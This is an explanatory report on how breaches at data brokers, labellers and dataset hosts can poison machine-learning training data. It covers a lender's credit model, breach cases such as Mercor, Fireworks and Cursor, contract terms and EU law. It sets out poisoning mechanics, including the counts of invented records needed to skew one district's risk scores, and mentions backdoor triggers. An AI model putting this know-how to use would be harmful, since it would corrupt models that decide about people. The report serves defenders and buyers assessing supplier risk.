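# Compromised data suppliers and the corruption of machine-learning training data

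## How outside data reaches a model and what a compromised supplier can change

Machine learning produces software from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm works through a large collection of past cases, called the training data, and adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers fit those cases. When the data is a table, each row, or record, is one example. The columns are features, which are the properties listed for every record, plus a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. A bank that wants to predict defaults would keep one record per past loan, with features such as the borrower's income and the size of the loan, and a label of "repaid" or "defaulted".

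Few organisations gather all their training data themselves. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, gives examples of outside sources. The nonprofit Common Crawl maintains a free archive of over 250 billion web pages, academics publish sets of labelled photographs, and the cloud company AWS and community sites such as Kaggle and GitHub host datasets that other people made. In this report, a data supplier is any outside body whose data goes into training: a commercial broker, a labelling firm, a dataset host, a public agency, or a service provider that holds data for its clients.

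A supplier is compromised when someone without authority gains the power to read or change what it holds or delivers. News reports of such break-ins usually focus on the theft of personal information, but a company that trains models on the supplier's data also has to worry that the intruder may have changed it. Deliberately tampering with training data to change what a model learns is called poisoning. Because a model derives its rules from the records it is trained on, anyone who can edit those records can influence the rules.

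### From the borrower to the training run

Suppose a lender wants a model that predicts which applicants will default. It has too few past loans of its own, so it buys 1,000,000 past-loan records from a broker. Before any tampering, 1,000 of these records (0.1%) come from one district, where 50 borrowers defaulted (5%) and 950 repaid.

By the time the lender's computers read those records, they have passed through several hands, and at nearly every stop somebody had a legitimate reason to change them. A plausible route looks like this:

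| Stop | What happens there | Who can write to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A branch makes the loan and logs repayments | The applicant (through the form), loan officers, the branch's software |
| Collector | A firm merges files from many branches and banks | Its staff and its import programs |
| Broker | A firm buys, matches, cleans and resells the merged file | Its staff and contractors, and any broker it buys from |
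| Labeller | Workers or scripts turn repayment histories into "repaid" or "defaulted" | Whoever assigns the labels, and often whoever runs the labelling platform |
| Host | A storage service keeps the file for download | Accounts with upload rights, the host's administrators |
| Buyer | The lender's data team removes duplicates and converts formats | The team and its scripts |
| Training run | The algorithm reads the file | Nobody needs to |

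An intruder who takes over any of these accounts gains its write access. Intel security researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) analyse a similar pipeline in *Threat Modeling for AI*. They point out that collection, selection, labelling and transformation all exist to modify or discard data, so an adversary who controls one of those steps can typically control any property of the raw data, and every later step takes in the result. An intruder can also reach data while it waits in a local buffer or travels to central storage.

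Validation and training, by contrast, only need to read the records. The lender can enforce this for training by giving the training job read-only access, which is easy and worth doing, though it protects only the bottom row of the table. At validation, an intruder who cannot change the records may still be able to loosen the criteria so that bad records pass. The bottom row also does not describe the whole risk for tabular foundation models, which take in example records alongside each new question. Poisoned records can therefore affect these models' predictions without any training. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines this setting.

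The broker's row probably leaves out the most. A data broker collects and sells data about people or businesses with whom it usually has no direct relationship. The FTC (2014), the US consumer-protection agency, studied nine such firms and found that they typically obtain and share information without the consumer's knowledge. Brokers also supply one another. According to the legal-news site Mondaq, the agency concluded that this makes it "virtually impossible" for a consumer to work out how a broker got a given fact. The study is old and takes the consumer's perspective, but a buyer of the data faces much the same problem. The 1,000 district records may have come through a second broker not named in the lender's contract.

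Sherman uses the example of a university website that hosts datasets for download. The questions are whether the university made the datasets or stores them for third parties, and whether those third parties can upload whatever they like.

### The operations open to an intruder

*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a compact notation for what an intruder may do. Let D be a training set of n pairs (x, y), where x is a list of d feature values and y is the label. A poisoning model takes D and a budget ρ and returns the set of files D′ that an intruder could produce from D with at most ρ changes. Chen and colleagues distinguish six cases by the changes each permits. The last column applies each case to the lender's file with a budget of 100.

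| Case | Permitted changes | Records afterwards | Possible size of the loan file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert | n to n + ρ | 1,000,000 to 1,000,100 |
| 2 | Delete | n − ρ to n | 999,900 to 1,000,000 |
| 3 | Modify | n | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | Insert, modify | n to n + ρ | 1,000,000 to 1,000,100 |
| 5 | Delete, modify | n − ρ to n | 999,900 to 1,000,000 |
| 6 | Insert, delete, modify | n − ρ to n + ρ | 999,900 to 1,000,100 |

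Modifying a record, also called alteration, means changing its feature values, its label or both. Insertion combined with deletion is not a separate case, because deleting k records and inserting k others can leave the same file as modifying k records. Similarly, deleting 40 records and inserting 60 is equivalent to modifying 40 and inserting 20, which falls under case 4. However, replacing a record takes two operations by deletion and insertion but only one by modification, so the meaning of a budget of 100 depends on how an author counts operations.

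The poison count is the number of tampered records, and the poison rate is their share of the whole training set. Both can mislead unless we also know the size of the group the intruder is targeting. One hundred tampered records are 0.01% of the lender's file but 10% of the district's records.

Chen and colleagues set up the six cases to compute certificates, which are proofs that a prediction stays the same if no more than a stated amount of training data was tampered with. A buyer who can rule out some operations can prove more. Their cases let a modified record turn into anything, which often overstates what an intruder can do. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) includes a separate, bounded setting in which an intruder can alter up to n samples, each only within fixed limits around its clean values. An intruder at a broker may well face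 such limits, since even a basic check would catch an implausible value such as an income of minus four million.

The six cases above leave out feature addition. An intruder, or a supplier acting on corrupted instructions, can add a new column to the table, such as a "neighbourhood stability score" for each borrower, without changing any existing value or adding or removing any records. Each x then goes from d values to d + 1, but the six cases hold d fixed. If the new column were counted as a modification, it would affect all 1,000,000 records and need a budget of ρ = n, so a guarantee against a few hundred changes would not cover it. Feature addition therefore needs a separate budget, most naturally counted in columns.

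Feature addition can happen through an ordinary data purchase, because some suppliers sell columns and no rows. A lender, for example, might buy one score per borrower and match it to its own loan records by identity number. In vertical federated learning, several parties similarly hold different features of the same people, and they train a model together without pooling their data. *A GAN-based data poisoning framework against anomaly detection in vertical federated learning* (2024) considers a malicious party that degrades the shared model by poisoning columns it already supplies. Feature addition brings in a new column instead, but in both cases a single supplier can affect the record of every person in the table.

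### Two meanings of availability

Security engineers and machine-learning researchers both use the words "integrity" and "availability", and they do not mean the same things by them.

In ordinary information security, integrity and availability are properties of the data. Data has integrity if nobody has changed it without authority, and it is available if the people entitled to it can reach it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use the terms this way and describe an attack on availability as withholding an asset, which an adversary can do by blocking access to it or deleting it.

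In the literature on poisoning, "availability" and "integrity" describe the model. Vassilev, in a presentation for NIST, the US standards institute, defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of timely and reliable access to the model, and an integrity violation as incorrect model output. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, sort attacks by purpose. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, which is what an attack on availability usually means in machine learning. A targeted attack makes the model get one chosen case wrong. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, so the attacker also needs a way to put the trigger into an input later.

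Security and machine-learning researchers use "availability" and "integrity" differently. If an intruder locks the broker's storage and demands a ransom, the lender's data is unavailable in the security sense, though every record in it may be correct. If the intruder scrambles the labels across the whole file, the lender can still download the data, but the data has lost its integrity in the security sense. A machine-learning researcher would call this a loss of availability, because the model trained on the data is worthless. If the intruder changes a few records so that one kind of applicant gets approved, researchers in both fields would call it a loss of integrity.

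This section defines effects by what happens to the model, because that is what matters to the lender. An integrity effect causes the model to make particular errors that suit the attacker while otherwise working normally. An availability effect makes the model too poor to use, or prevents anyone from training it because the data is missing or unusable. The lender will generally notice an availability effect, but an integrity effect can go unnoticed in a working model for years.

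### What an intruder gains over an outsider

Much of the poisoning literature concerns an outsider who posts false web pages and waits for a crawler to collect them. Lu and colleagues state that an attacker can normally only add new records without breaching the defender's database. They set aside attacks that change existing records as perhaps less realistic, because such attacks assume a compromised database. That assumption holds when someone has broken into a supplier's database.

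Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues name the two positions by what the adversary can do. An outsider can "contribute", which means write without reading. An intruder with full control can "make arbitrary changes", which in their scheme includes the power to read everything and to delete. They also describe a dataset built from two sources, one controlled by the adversary and one trusted. The adversary can make limited changes to the controlled source, since the tampered records must still pass manual inspection, but can neither read nor write to the trusted one. This adversary can therefore only contribute to the dataset as a whole. If the lender had bought half its file elsewhere, an intruder at the broker would be an insider for the broker's half and close to an outsider for the whole file.

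The ability to delete and alter records clearly gives a supplier extra power. Reading the clean data can also help a great deal for certain learning problems, as Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*. This benefit is less obvious, because an outsider may already know roughly what loan records look like. The paper compares a data-aware attacker, who sees the actual training records before choosing the poison, with a data-oblivious attacker, who must choose without seeing them.

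The main theorem concerns Lasso, a method that fits a linear formula and at the same time decides which features belong in it. Given a table of features X and outcomes Y, Lasso picks the coefficients θ that minimise

(1/n)·‖Y − Xθ‖² + (2λ/n)·‖θ‖₁.

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and Lasso selects the features whose coefficients remain non-zero. The attacker may insert k records of limited size (without the limit, one enormous record could swamp the rest) and wins if this changes which features Lasso selects. Deng and colleagues show that for any k, and for any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂ (1% and 99%, for example), there is a feature-selection problem on normally distributed data in which no oblivious attacker wins with probability above ε₁, while a data-aware attacker wins with probability at least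 ε₂. The oblivious attacker in this theorem knows the distribution of the data exactly and lacks only the particular sample.

The proof relies on the fact that, with enough irrelevant features, one of them will by chance correlate with the outcome in a particular sample so closely that a few inserted records are enough to get it included in the formula. The data-aware attacker can find this feature by examining the sample, but the oblivious attacker has to guess, because every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be the one before the sample is drawn.

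That mechanism needs a table with far more features than records. In their simulation, Deng and colleagues used 300 records with 500,000 features, and an attacker who picked a feature blindly needed significantly more poison on average. Results were similar on two medical datasets, each with thousands of gene measurements on fewer than 200 patients, where even an attacker who had seen half the records could not identify the weakest feature. On MNIST, a less noisy collection of handwritten digits, partial knowledge helped the attacker sooner. A loan file with a million records and perhaps forty features is far narrower than the tables in the theorem, so the Lasso result alone should not worry the lender much.

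The same authors' result on classification is closer to the lender's problem, though still simplified. The task is to separate two classes of points in a plane with a straight line through the origin, and the learner picks the line that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the attacker inserts εn records, data-aware insertion can raise the error by an amount proportional to ε, and oblivious insertion by at most an amount proportional to ε². Ignoring constants, at ε = 1% these increases are 1 and 0.01 percentage points. The gap can be even wider for deletion. A data-aware attacker can again raise the error by an amount proportional to ε, by removing the records that would distinguish two candidate lines, while oblivious deletion achieves almost nothing because it leaves a smaller but still honest sample.

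This result assumes that the oblivious attacker, unlike the attacker in the Lasso theorem, does not know where the true line is. That assumption favors the defender, because a real outsider usually has some idea of who defaults on loans and would do more damage than the result allows.

In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) later proved that a learner who can withstand an adversary who has not seen the sample can also withstand one who has, if the learner collects a larger sample and trains on a random part of it. They conclude that keeping a dataset private does not give much more robustness than publishing it. This is compatible with the earlier result because Deng and colleagues compare two attackers against the same learner and the same number of records, whereas Blanc and Valiant let the learner change its method and collect more.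 Their guarantee requires a sample that grows with the fourth power of the number of records the learner finally uses. Even ignoring the other factors in the bound, it would cover training on only about 32 of the lender's 1,000,000 records. They suggest that practitioners try subsampling anyway, and it may work far better than the theorem guarantees.

The equivalence also fails in some settings. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) studied how to estimate an unknown distribution from samples. They found a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when the adversary adds points without seeing the sample, but that no learner can estimate, with any amount of data, when the adversary sees the sample first. This result is compatible with Blanc and Valiant's theorem because the extra data their theorem requires grows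 with the number of possible values a record can take, and that number has no limit in the distributions Lechner and colleagues use. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived. Fixed-length fields limit the number of values a loan record can take, so the counterexample probably has little bearing on the lender.

A buyer needs to know how much of the training file the compromised supplier could see. If one broker supplied the whole file, it is prudent to assume that the intruder read all of it and used that to choose what to change.

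## Judging a data supplier by its access, its breaches and its contract

The lender cannot inspect the broker's servers, and most of what it hears about the broker's security will come from the broker. It can still find out a good deal before signing if it asks in a sensible order:

1. Who are the suppliers, and who supplies them? The list should run back to the branches that made the loans, and should include the software and cloud services the broker uses to handle the records.
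2. Who can write to the records at each stop? This covers people, programs and access keys.
3. If somebody changed a record, what would reveal it? The broker should be able to name the log or stored copy that would show the change, and everyone who could tamper with that log or copy.
4. What will the contract oblige the supplier to do?

The contract comes last because the other answers determine what it should include. A lender that starts from a standard contract will probably get a promise to report break-ins at the broker, but no promise about the second broker that supplied the 1,000 district records. The cyber-security agencies of eight countries recommend a similar approach in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (March 2026). They advise organisations to identify suppliers and subcontractors, assess how each one handles data, and write security requirements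 into contracts. They also recommend an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of a system's components.

The lender will usually have to ask more than once who has write access. A broker may first answer "only our data team", and a follow-up question may reveal an import program, a contractor's support login and a key issued to an analytics firm two years ago. The lender should ask whether each of these can change the records or only read them, and what else it gives access to.

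### Mercor and the suppliers behind a supplier

Mercor, a startup, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. According to the company's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), malware in certain versions of the software tool LiteLLM let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and the intruder downloaded data.

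LiteLLM's own dates fit the start of that period. According to its *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions were available on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March. *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, gives the same time and adds that the packages were permanently removed by 16:00 UTC. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the release to 27 March, but that would mean Mercor's intruder got in three days before the malware was released.

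The intruder still had access six days after PyPI withdrew the malware. The malware had searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, then sent them to the attacker. Stolen credentials generally work until someone replaces them, so a customer should ask a supplier when it replaced the last exposed credential, which may be long after it removed the malware.

Mercor's notice also mistakenly calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool". LiteLLM is a library that connects applications to AI services. The scanner was Trivy, which LiteLLM's developers ran as a security check while building their software, and they believe the compromise began there. On that account, the attack passed from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor before it threatened the AI companies that buy Mercor's data. A customer that listed only the firms from which Mercor gets data would have missed both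 Trivy and LiteLLM.

A buyer cannot investigate every package a supplier installs, but it can ask whether the supplier keeps an inventory of its software and whether it "pins" each component to a set version instead of automatically accepting the newest. LiteLLM reported that customers who ran its official packaged image were not affected, because that image pins its components.

The Next Web reported that by early April Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI was investigating but had not paused its projects. The AI companies were reportedly worried about trade secrets, such as how they select data and instruct labellers. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. Reports that the exposed material included customers' datasets were unconfirmed, according to Nolan.

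Mercor has disclosed theft but not tampering. Its notice is weak evidence about tampering, because Mercor wrote it to the experts who work for it, about their personal information. Meta would not expect to learn from such a letter that someone had changed its labels. The malware searched for database passwords, so a customer would want to know whether any password it took from Mercor allowed changes to the data. Theft can also make later tampering easier, since an intruder who has read the labelling instructions knows what the reviewers look for.

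### How read access became write access at Cursor

Fireworks AI runs AI models and training jobs for more than 10,000 customers, so it holds data for them. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins at the company in October 2026. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. In the second, on 24 October, attackers came in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and reached datasets and billing records.

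In its first bulletin on the breach, Fireworks reported no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' datasets or training data. In its update of 9 November, it reported that the attacker had reached datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts. The security engineer David (2026) compares the two bulletins in *Fireworks AI Breach*. Fireworks also temporarily closed self-service uploading and downloading of datasets, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Closing uploads is a sensible precaution against tampering, though Fireworks has not reported any tampering.

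The ride-hailing company Uber had built a cloud environment for its vendor Fireworks. David reports that an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there without triggering Uber's alerts. When the lender asks what would reveal a change, it should keep in mind that a broker's alerts may detect an outsider but miss an attacker who logs in as an employee.

The coding-tool company Cursor offers the clearest example of an attacker moving from reading to writing. Press and security commentators reported that credentials in stolen agent traces, which are logs of what an AI coding assistant did during a session, led to a tampered software extension. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, confirms this, with more steps in between:

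1. Cursor shared traces with Fireworks through a storage bucket, and the key it issued to Fireworks could only read them. Cursor had permission to use these traces for model training.
2. An attacker obtained the key and copied data from the bucket. A small number of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. Those credentials opened some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used. There the attacker reached archived source code, customer-support conversations and further credentials.
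4. With a credential from this internal material, the attacker placed malicious copies of an extension, Anthropic's Claude Code, on the cache that served Cursor's extension marketplace.

The attacker used read access to one system to gain write access to another, and wrote to a store of software. Cursor has not reported any change to the traces or to other training data. A supplier that says "the key was read-only" has therefore not fully answered a question about write access. A buyer should also ask whether the stored data contains passwords or keys. A table of loan repayments is unlikely to, but support emails, program code and activity logs often do.

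The altered extension was available for about 11 hours on 29 October, to at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's *Security notice* of the same day. Cursor identified one malicious version in that notice and two in its November update. The original extension in Open VSX, the registry from which Cursor's marketplace draws, stayed clean. Similarly, a dataset can be sound at its origin but altered at the host from which the buyer downloads it.

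### Two older cases

In late 2023 the security firm Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, for Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords. It found more than 1,600 valid tokens. Of these, 655 carried write permission, including 77 with write permission over organisations' accounts. Anyone who found the tokens with write permission could have replaced files under a trusted publisher's name. Lasso told the affected organisations, and it did not report that anyone had used the tokens to alter a dataset. Its count does not show how often people abused exposed tokens.

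The other case involves firms much like the lender's broker. In September 2013 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that the operators of SSNDOB, a website selling Social Security numbers and birth dates, controlled hacked servers inside LexisNexis, Dun & Bradstreet and Kroll Background America. The first two are data brokers, and Kroll's unit ran background checks on job applicants. Krebs traced some of this access back to the spring, months earlier. LexisNexis said at the time that it had found no evidence that the intruders had reached customer or consumer data. Krebs did not report any altered records, and SSNDOB only needed to read the data to sell it.

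### Whether a supplier break-in has poisoned a model

No supplier break-in is publicly known to have poisoned a model. In a short case study, the eight agencies (NCSC New Zealand and its partners) write that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". They attribute this to "joint reporting on AI data security" but do not identify it further. They add that other research from 2025 found several organisations had been victims.

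The joint reporting is probably CISA, NSA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet released with international partners in May 2025. The 2026 guidance refers readers to a page with the same title. The sheet's executive summary discusses potential risks from data integrity problems, and CISA's announcement of the sheet, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), describes risks that "may arise". Neither passage names an attacker, a victim or a poisoned model. These passages don't support the word "confirmed" in the 2026 guidance, though the agencies may know of cases they cannot publish.

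The other research the agencies had in mind may be a 2025 survey by IO, a British compliance-software company. About a quarter of its roughly 3,000 respondents, security managers in Britain and the United States, said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year. If so, the survey adds little, because a manager who answered yes may have been thinking of a suspected attempt or of bad data with an innocent cause, and the answer does not show whether a supplier was involved.

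Outsiders have tried to poison models. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. They used a button that every Gmail user has. The agencies' sentence is therefore true of some adversaries, but it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model by breaking into a supplier.

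The lender can take some comfort from the lack of known cases of tampering, because the intruders at Mercor, Fireworks and the 2013 brokers appear to have wanted money, and they could get it faster by selling data or access than by corrupting a model and waiting for someone to deploy it. But altered records are easy to miss, and a supplier without a good change log may never discover them. Breach notices also tend to concern stolen personal information. The public record therefore shows that intruders get into data suppliers, but it is a poor guide to how often they alter anything. I expect tampering to be much rarer than theft, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

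*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, offers some evidence on how exposed companies are. 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data, 6.6% said they could, and the other 21.8% gave neither answer.

The 71.6% figure covers only access to the final training data. Someone may already have tampered with the data at its source, so the figure is not the share of companies that are safe from poisoning. Grosse and colleagues therefore looked at where this group's data came from, and found that 47.1% used no public data, while 17.4% took more than half of their training data from public sources. The survey did not measure how much data companies bought from commercial suppliers. The lender could truthfully answer that no third party can access its training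 file even if it had bought every record in it from one broker.

Grosse and colleagues also found that research often assumes a more powerful attacker than companies face. Of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, 13 altered 10–30% of the training data, but fewer than 10.7% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources. Most used either little public data or a great deal. The criticism is fair for studies of outsiders, but an intruder at the lender's only broker may be able to alter any share of the file, and would make few changes mainly to avoid notice.

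### What to put in the contract

Under Sherman's "Know Your Supplier" proposal, an organisation that obtains data from others should make sure that every party in the chain protects it against both ordinary security risks and those specific to AI. He also argues that access controls and encryption are not enough to address poisoning, and that the data itself must be filtered.

That argument works best for data that outsiders may legitimately contribute, such as web pages. Encryption doesn't prevent a page's owner from writing something false. But at a broker, the danger is an intruder with write access, and good access controls are the first defense. The lender needs the broker to have these controls, and it also needs its own checks in case they fail.

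A contract can require both the controls and the records that make later checks possible. For the loan file, the main terms would be these:

| Term | What the lender should ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notice | Notice within a fixed number of hours of any suspected access to systems that can read or change the records, then regular updates | Early accounts are often incomplete |
| Change log | The time, account and content of every insertion, deletion and alteration, stored beyond the reach of accounts that edit the records | An intruder may be using a valid login |
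| Retained copies | An unchanged copy of each delivery, which both sides keep for as long as the model is in use | Without an earlier copy, nobody can identify the changed records |
| Certification | A current report from an independent auditor that covers the systems holding these records | The broker's own description may be too generous |
| Audit and subcontractors | A right to inspect, and the same terms for the broker's own suppliers | The second broker has no contract with the lender |

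The breach-notice clause needs the most careful wording. Many contracts require notice only when the supplier has confirmed that someone took personal data. For training data, suspected access should trigger notice, and the supplier should have to state whether the intruder had write access. Notice times can vary a lot even at one company. Attackers used the compromised credentials to reach Uber's data on 7 October, and Fireworks told Uber two days later, according to David. The workplace software company Notion first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, nine days after the second break-in.

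Fireworks also got the scope wrong in its first message to Notion. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that Fireworks at first described a small set of accessed data, which Notion found to be synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final dataset, which included customers' chat transcripts. Notion had already disconnected its systems by the morning of 3 November and deleted its data at Fireworks the next day. Deletion is reasonable when a buyer fears further theft, but a buyer that fears tampering should first secure a copy, because the altered records are the evidence. A retained-copies clause should stop either side from deleting those records during an investigation.

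A change log is useful only if the intruder cannot edit it. If the account that corrects loan records can also rewrite the log, an intruder using that account can hide their changes. The lender should also ask how long the broker keeps the entries. In the 2013 cases, intruders had access for months, so a log that covers 30 days could have missed the start of the intrusion.

The eight agencies also suggest terms such as audit rights, continuity-of-service requirements and a written division of security responsibilities. NCSC New Zealand and its partners also want suppliers, including indirect ones, to report incidents when they discover them. A small lender may not get all this from a large broker. If it has to choose, it should probably give up the right to inspect before the retained copies, since it can keep its own copy of each delivery without anyone's permission.

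### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the lender's model would be high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised parties to alter how they work. Where appropriate, this must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning. Article 10's data governance rules cover how an organisation collected its data and where the data came from.

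These duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it into use under its own name, so the lender remains responsible for them even when a broker supplied the data. The Act lets the provider choose its measures and does not prescribe a particular test for poisoned records. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and third parties that supply tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system. It does not mention datasets, so a careful lender would write the information and access rights it needs into its data contract.

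The dates have moved since the EU passed the Act in 2024. The original text applied the duties for credit scoring and similar systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Parliament and the Council supported those later dates in 2026, and a lender should confirm the date for its own system in the Act's consolidated text. Since 2 August 2025, separate rules have required makers of general-purpose models to document the type and provenance of their training data, with an exemption for some openly released models.

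The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also covers tampering, because it counts unauthorised alteration and loss of personal data as breaches, alongside disclosure. A company that processes data on the lender's behalf must tell the lender about a breach without undue delay. But a broker that sells its own records is usually legally responsible for them itself. Its duty is then to notify the regulator and, in serious cases, the people in the records. It may not have to tell the lender unless their contract requires it.

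### What a supplier's attestation can prove

After a break-in, or before a sale, the broker may sign an attestation that its data is sound. The attestation's value depends on what the broker did before signing. A digital signature on the file's hash can prove that the lender received exactly the file the broker approved, but not that the file was right when the broker approved it. If an intruder altered 100 of the district's records on Monday and the broker signed the file on Tuesday, the signature will still verify. NCSC New Zealand and its partners likewise note that checksums, hashes and signatures do not cover changes made before publication.

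Security certificates and audit reports have a similar limit. An auditor who certifies a company under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 examines how it manages information security. A SOC 2 report, common in the United States, gives an auditor's opinion on a company's controls, either on one date or over a period. The lender can learn from either one whether the broker reviews its access rights and keeps logs, but the auditor does not compare last year's loan records with this year's.

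When a supplier says "we have found no evidence of tampering," the buyer should ask where it looked. A supplier with a protected log and an old copy of the data can say this after a real search, but a supplier with neither can honestly say the same thing because it had nothing to search.

LiteLLM made a stronger statement after its own break-in. The company says it computed a hash for each release from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, scanned the release for known signs of the malware and compared its contents with the matching entry in the source-code repository. It published the results with the hashes so that users could check their own copies. The repository was a useful reference because LiteLLM had found no malicious code in it.

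A data broker can make such a statement only if it kept an independent record before the intruder arrived. Suppose it compares the lender's 1,000,000 records with a protected copy from before the break-in and finds 1,312 differences. Its change log shows that 1,290 were ordinary corrections, which leaves 22 unexplained. The lender can act on that result, and if the broker lied about it, the signed attestation will help the lender claim damages.

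## Inserted records in models that score and classify

An intruder at the lender's broker can add invented borrowers to the loan file. Their effect depends on how many genuine records they compete with, which is easiest to see with an average. If n genuine values have mean μ, and the intruder adds m records that all have the value v, the mean moves by

m(v − μ)/(n + m).

If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the mean is the default rate. For the 1,000-record district, n = 1,000 and μ = 0.05. Adding 50 invented defaulters (m = 50, v = 1) raises the rate by 50 × 0.95/1,050, or about 4.5 percentage points. The district now has 100 defaults in 1,050 records, a rate of 9.5% instead of 5%. A lender that refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 8% might start turning away the whole district, although its real borrowers are as reliable as before.

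The same 50 records are 0.005% of the whole table and cannot move its default rate by more than 0.005 percentage points. If the overall rate is also 5%, chance alone would make it vary by about 0.02 points, so a check on the total will miss them. In the district, chance variation is about 0.7 points, so a jump of 4.5 points stands out. A buyer who compares each district with last year's figures would probably catch it, but an intruder may choose a group that the buyer's reports don't list separately.

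Because most borrowers repay, an intruder needs far fewer records to make a safe group look risky than to make a risky group look safe. Fifty invented borrowers who repaid (v = 0) lower the district's default rate only from 5% to about 4.8%, and halving it would take 1,000 of them. Default labels have a fixed range, which limits how much one record can change the rate. Without a limit on incomes, a single invented borrower earning $1 billion would raise the district's average income by nearly $1 million.

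### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Most models fit many numbers at once, so no single formula gives the effect of a false record. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, describe poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for

the set P that maximises W(V, θ\*(P)),

where θ\*(P) is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ).

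D is the clean training set. P is the set of false records, which is limited in size and in the values its records can take. θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and L is the training loss, which is the model's error on its training records plus any penalty such as Lasso's. The learner fits the model to the clean and false records together (D ∪ P) and gets θ\*(P). V is a set of untampered records on which the attacker evaluates the fitted model, and W is a measure of how well the model serves the attacker on V, for example the size of its errors.

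The learner's half of the problem is ordinary training, carried out correctly, and the attacker's goal enters only through V and W. V contains only the cases the attacker wants the model to get wrong if the goal is an integrity effect, and it represents everyone if the goal is an availability effect.

The district average is the smallest case of this problem because θ is a single number. The mean minimises squared error, so the formula for the shift gives the exact answer. To find the best set P for a larger model, the attacker would have to refit the model for every candidate set. Researchers instead improve a starting set in small steps and stop when further changes bring no improvement. Their results are therefore a lower limit on what the best set of false records could do.

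### Attacks on a subgroup

Whether the 50 invented defaulters affect only their district depends on the model. In a simple formula with no district column, they would affect the predictions for everyone who resembles them. A flexible model can learn a separate rule for the district, and its prediction there will behave much like the district average.

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues tested attacks of this kind. Using records the model had not trained on, they measured target damage, which is the rise in the error rate among members of the chosen group, and collateral damage, which is the rise among everyone else. A successful attack has high target damage and low collateral damage.

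The simulated attacker could only add records and never saw the training set, but did have a separate set of similar records. The researchers chose groups to attack either by matching listed features, such as education, race and gender, or by having an algorithm sort the records into 100 clusters, each containing records that a trained model treated as similar. The false records were realistic members of the group with a wrong label. The attacker added half as many of them as there were records in the group, the same number or twice as many.

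The table gives results for clustered groups when the false records equalled the group in number. The figures are percentage points of added error.

| Data and task | Worst group | Average of the five worst groups | Average collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult: does a person earn over $50,000? | 37.5 | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| UTKFace: gender from a photograph | 50.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB: is a film review positive? | 20.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
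| CIFAR-10: which of ten objects is in the picture? | 73.8 | 61.6 | 1.3 |

An attack on the worst-affected group of faces needed only 29 false photographs in a training set of 7,000. Attacks generally did more damage to large models than to small ones, possibly because large models learn more group-specific rules. Groups defined by listed features were usually harder to attack, but the damage could still be serious. In the income data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker added twice as many false records as the group had members.

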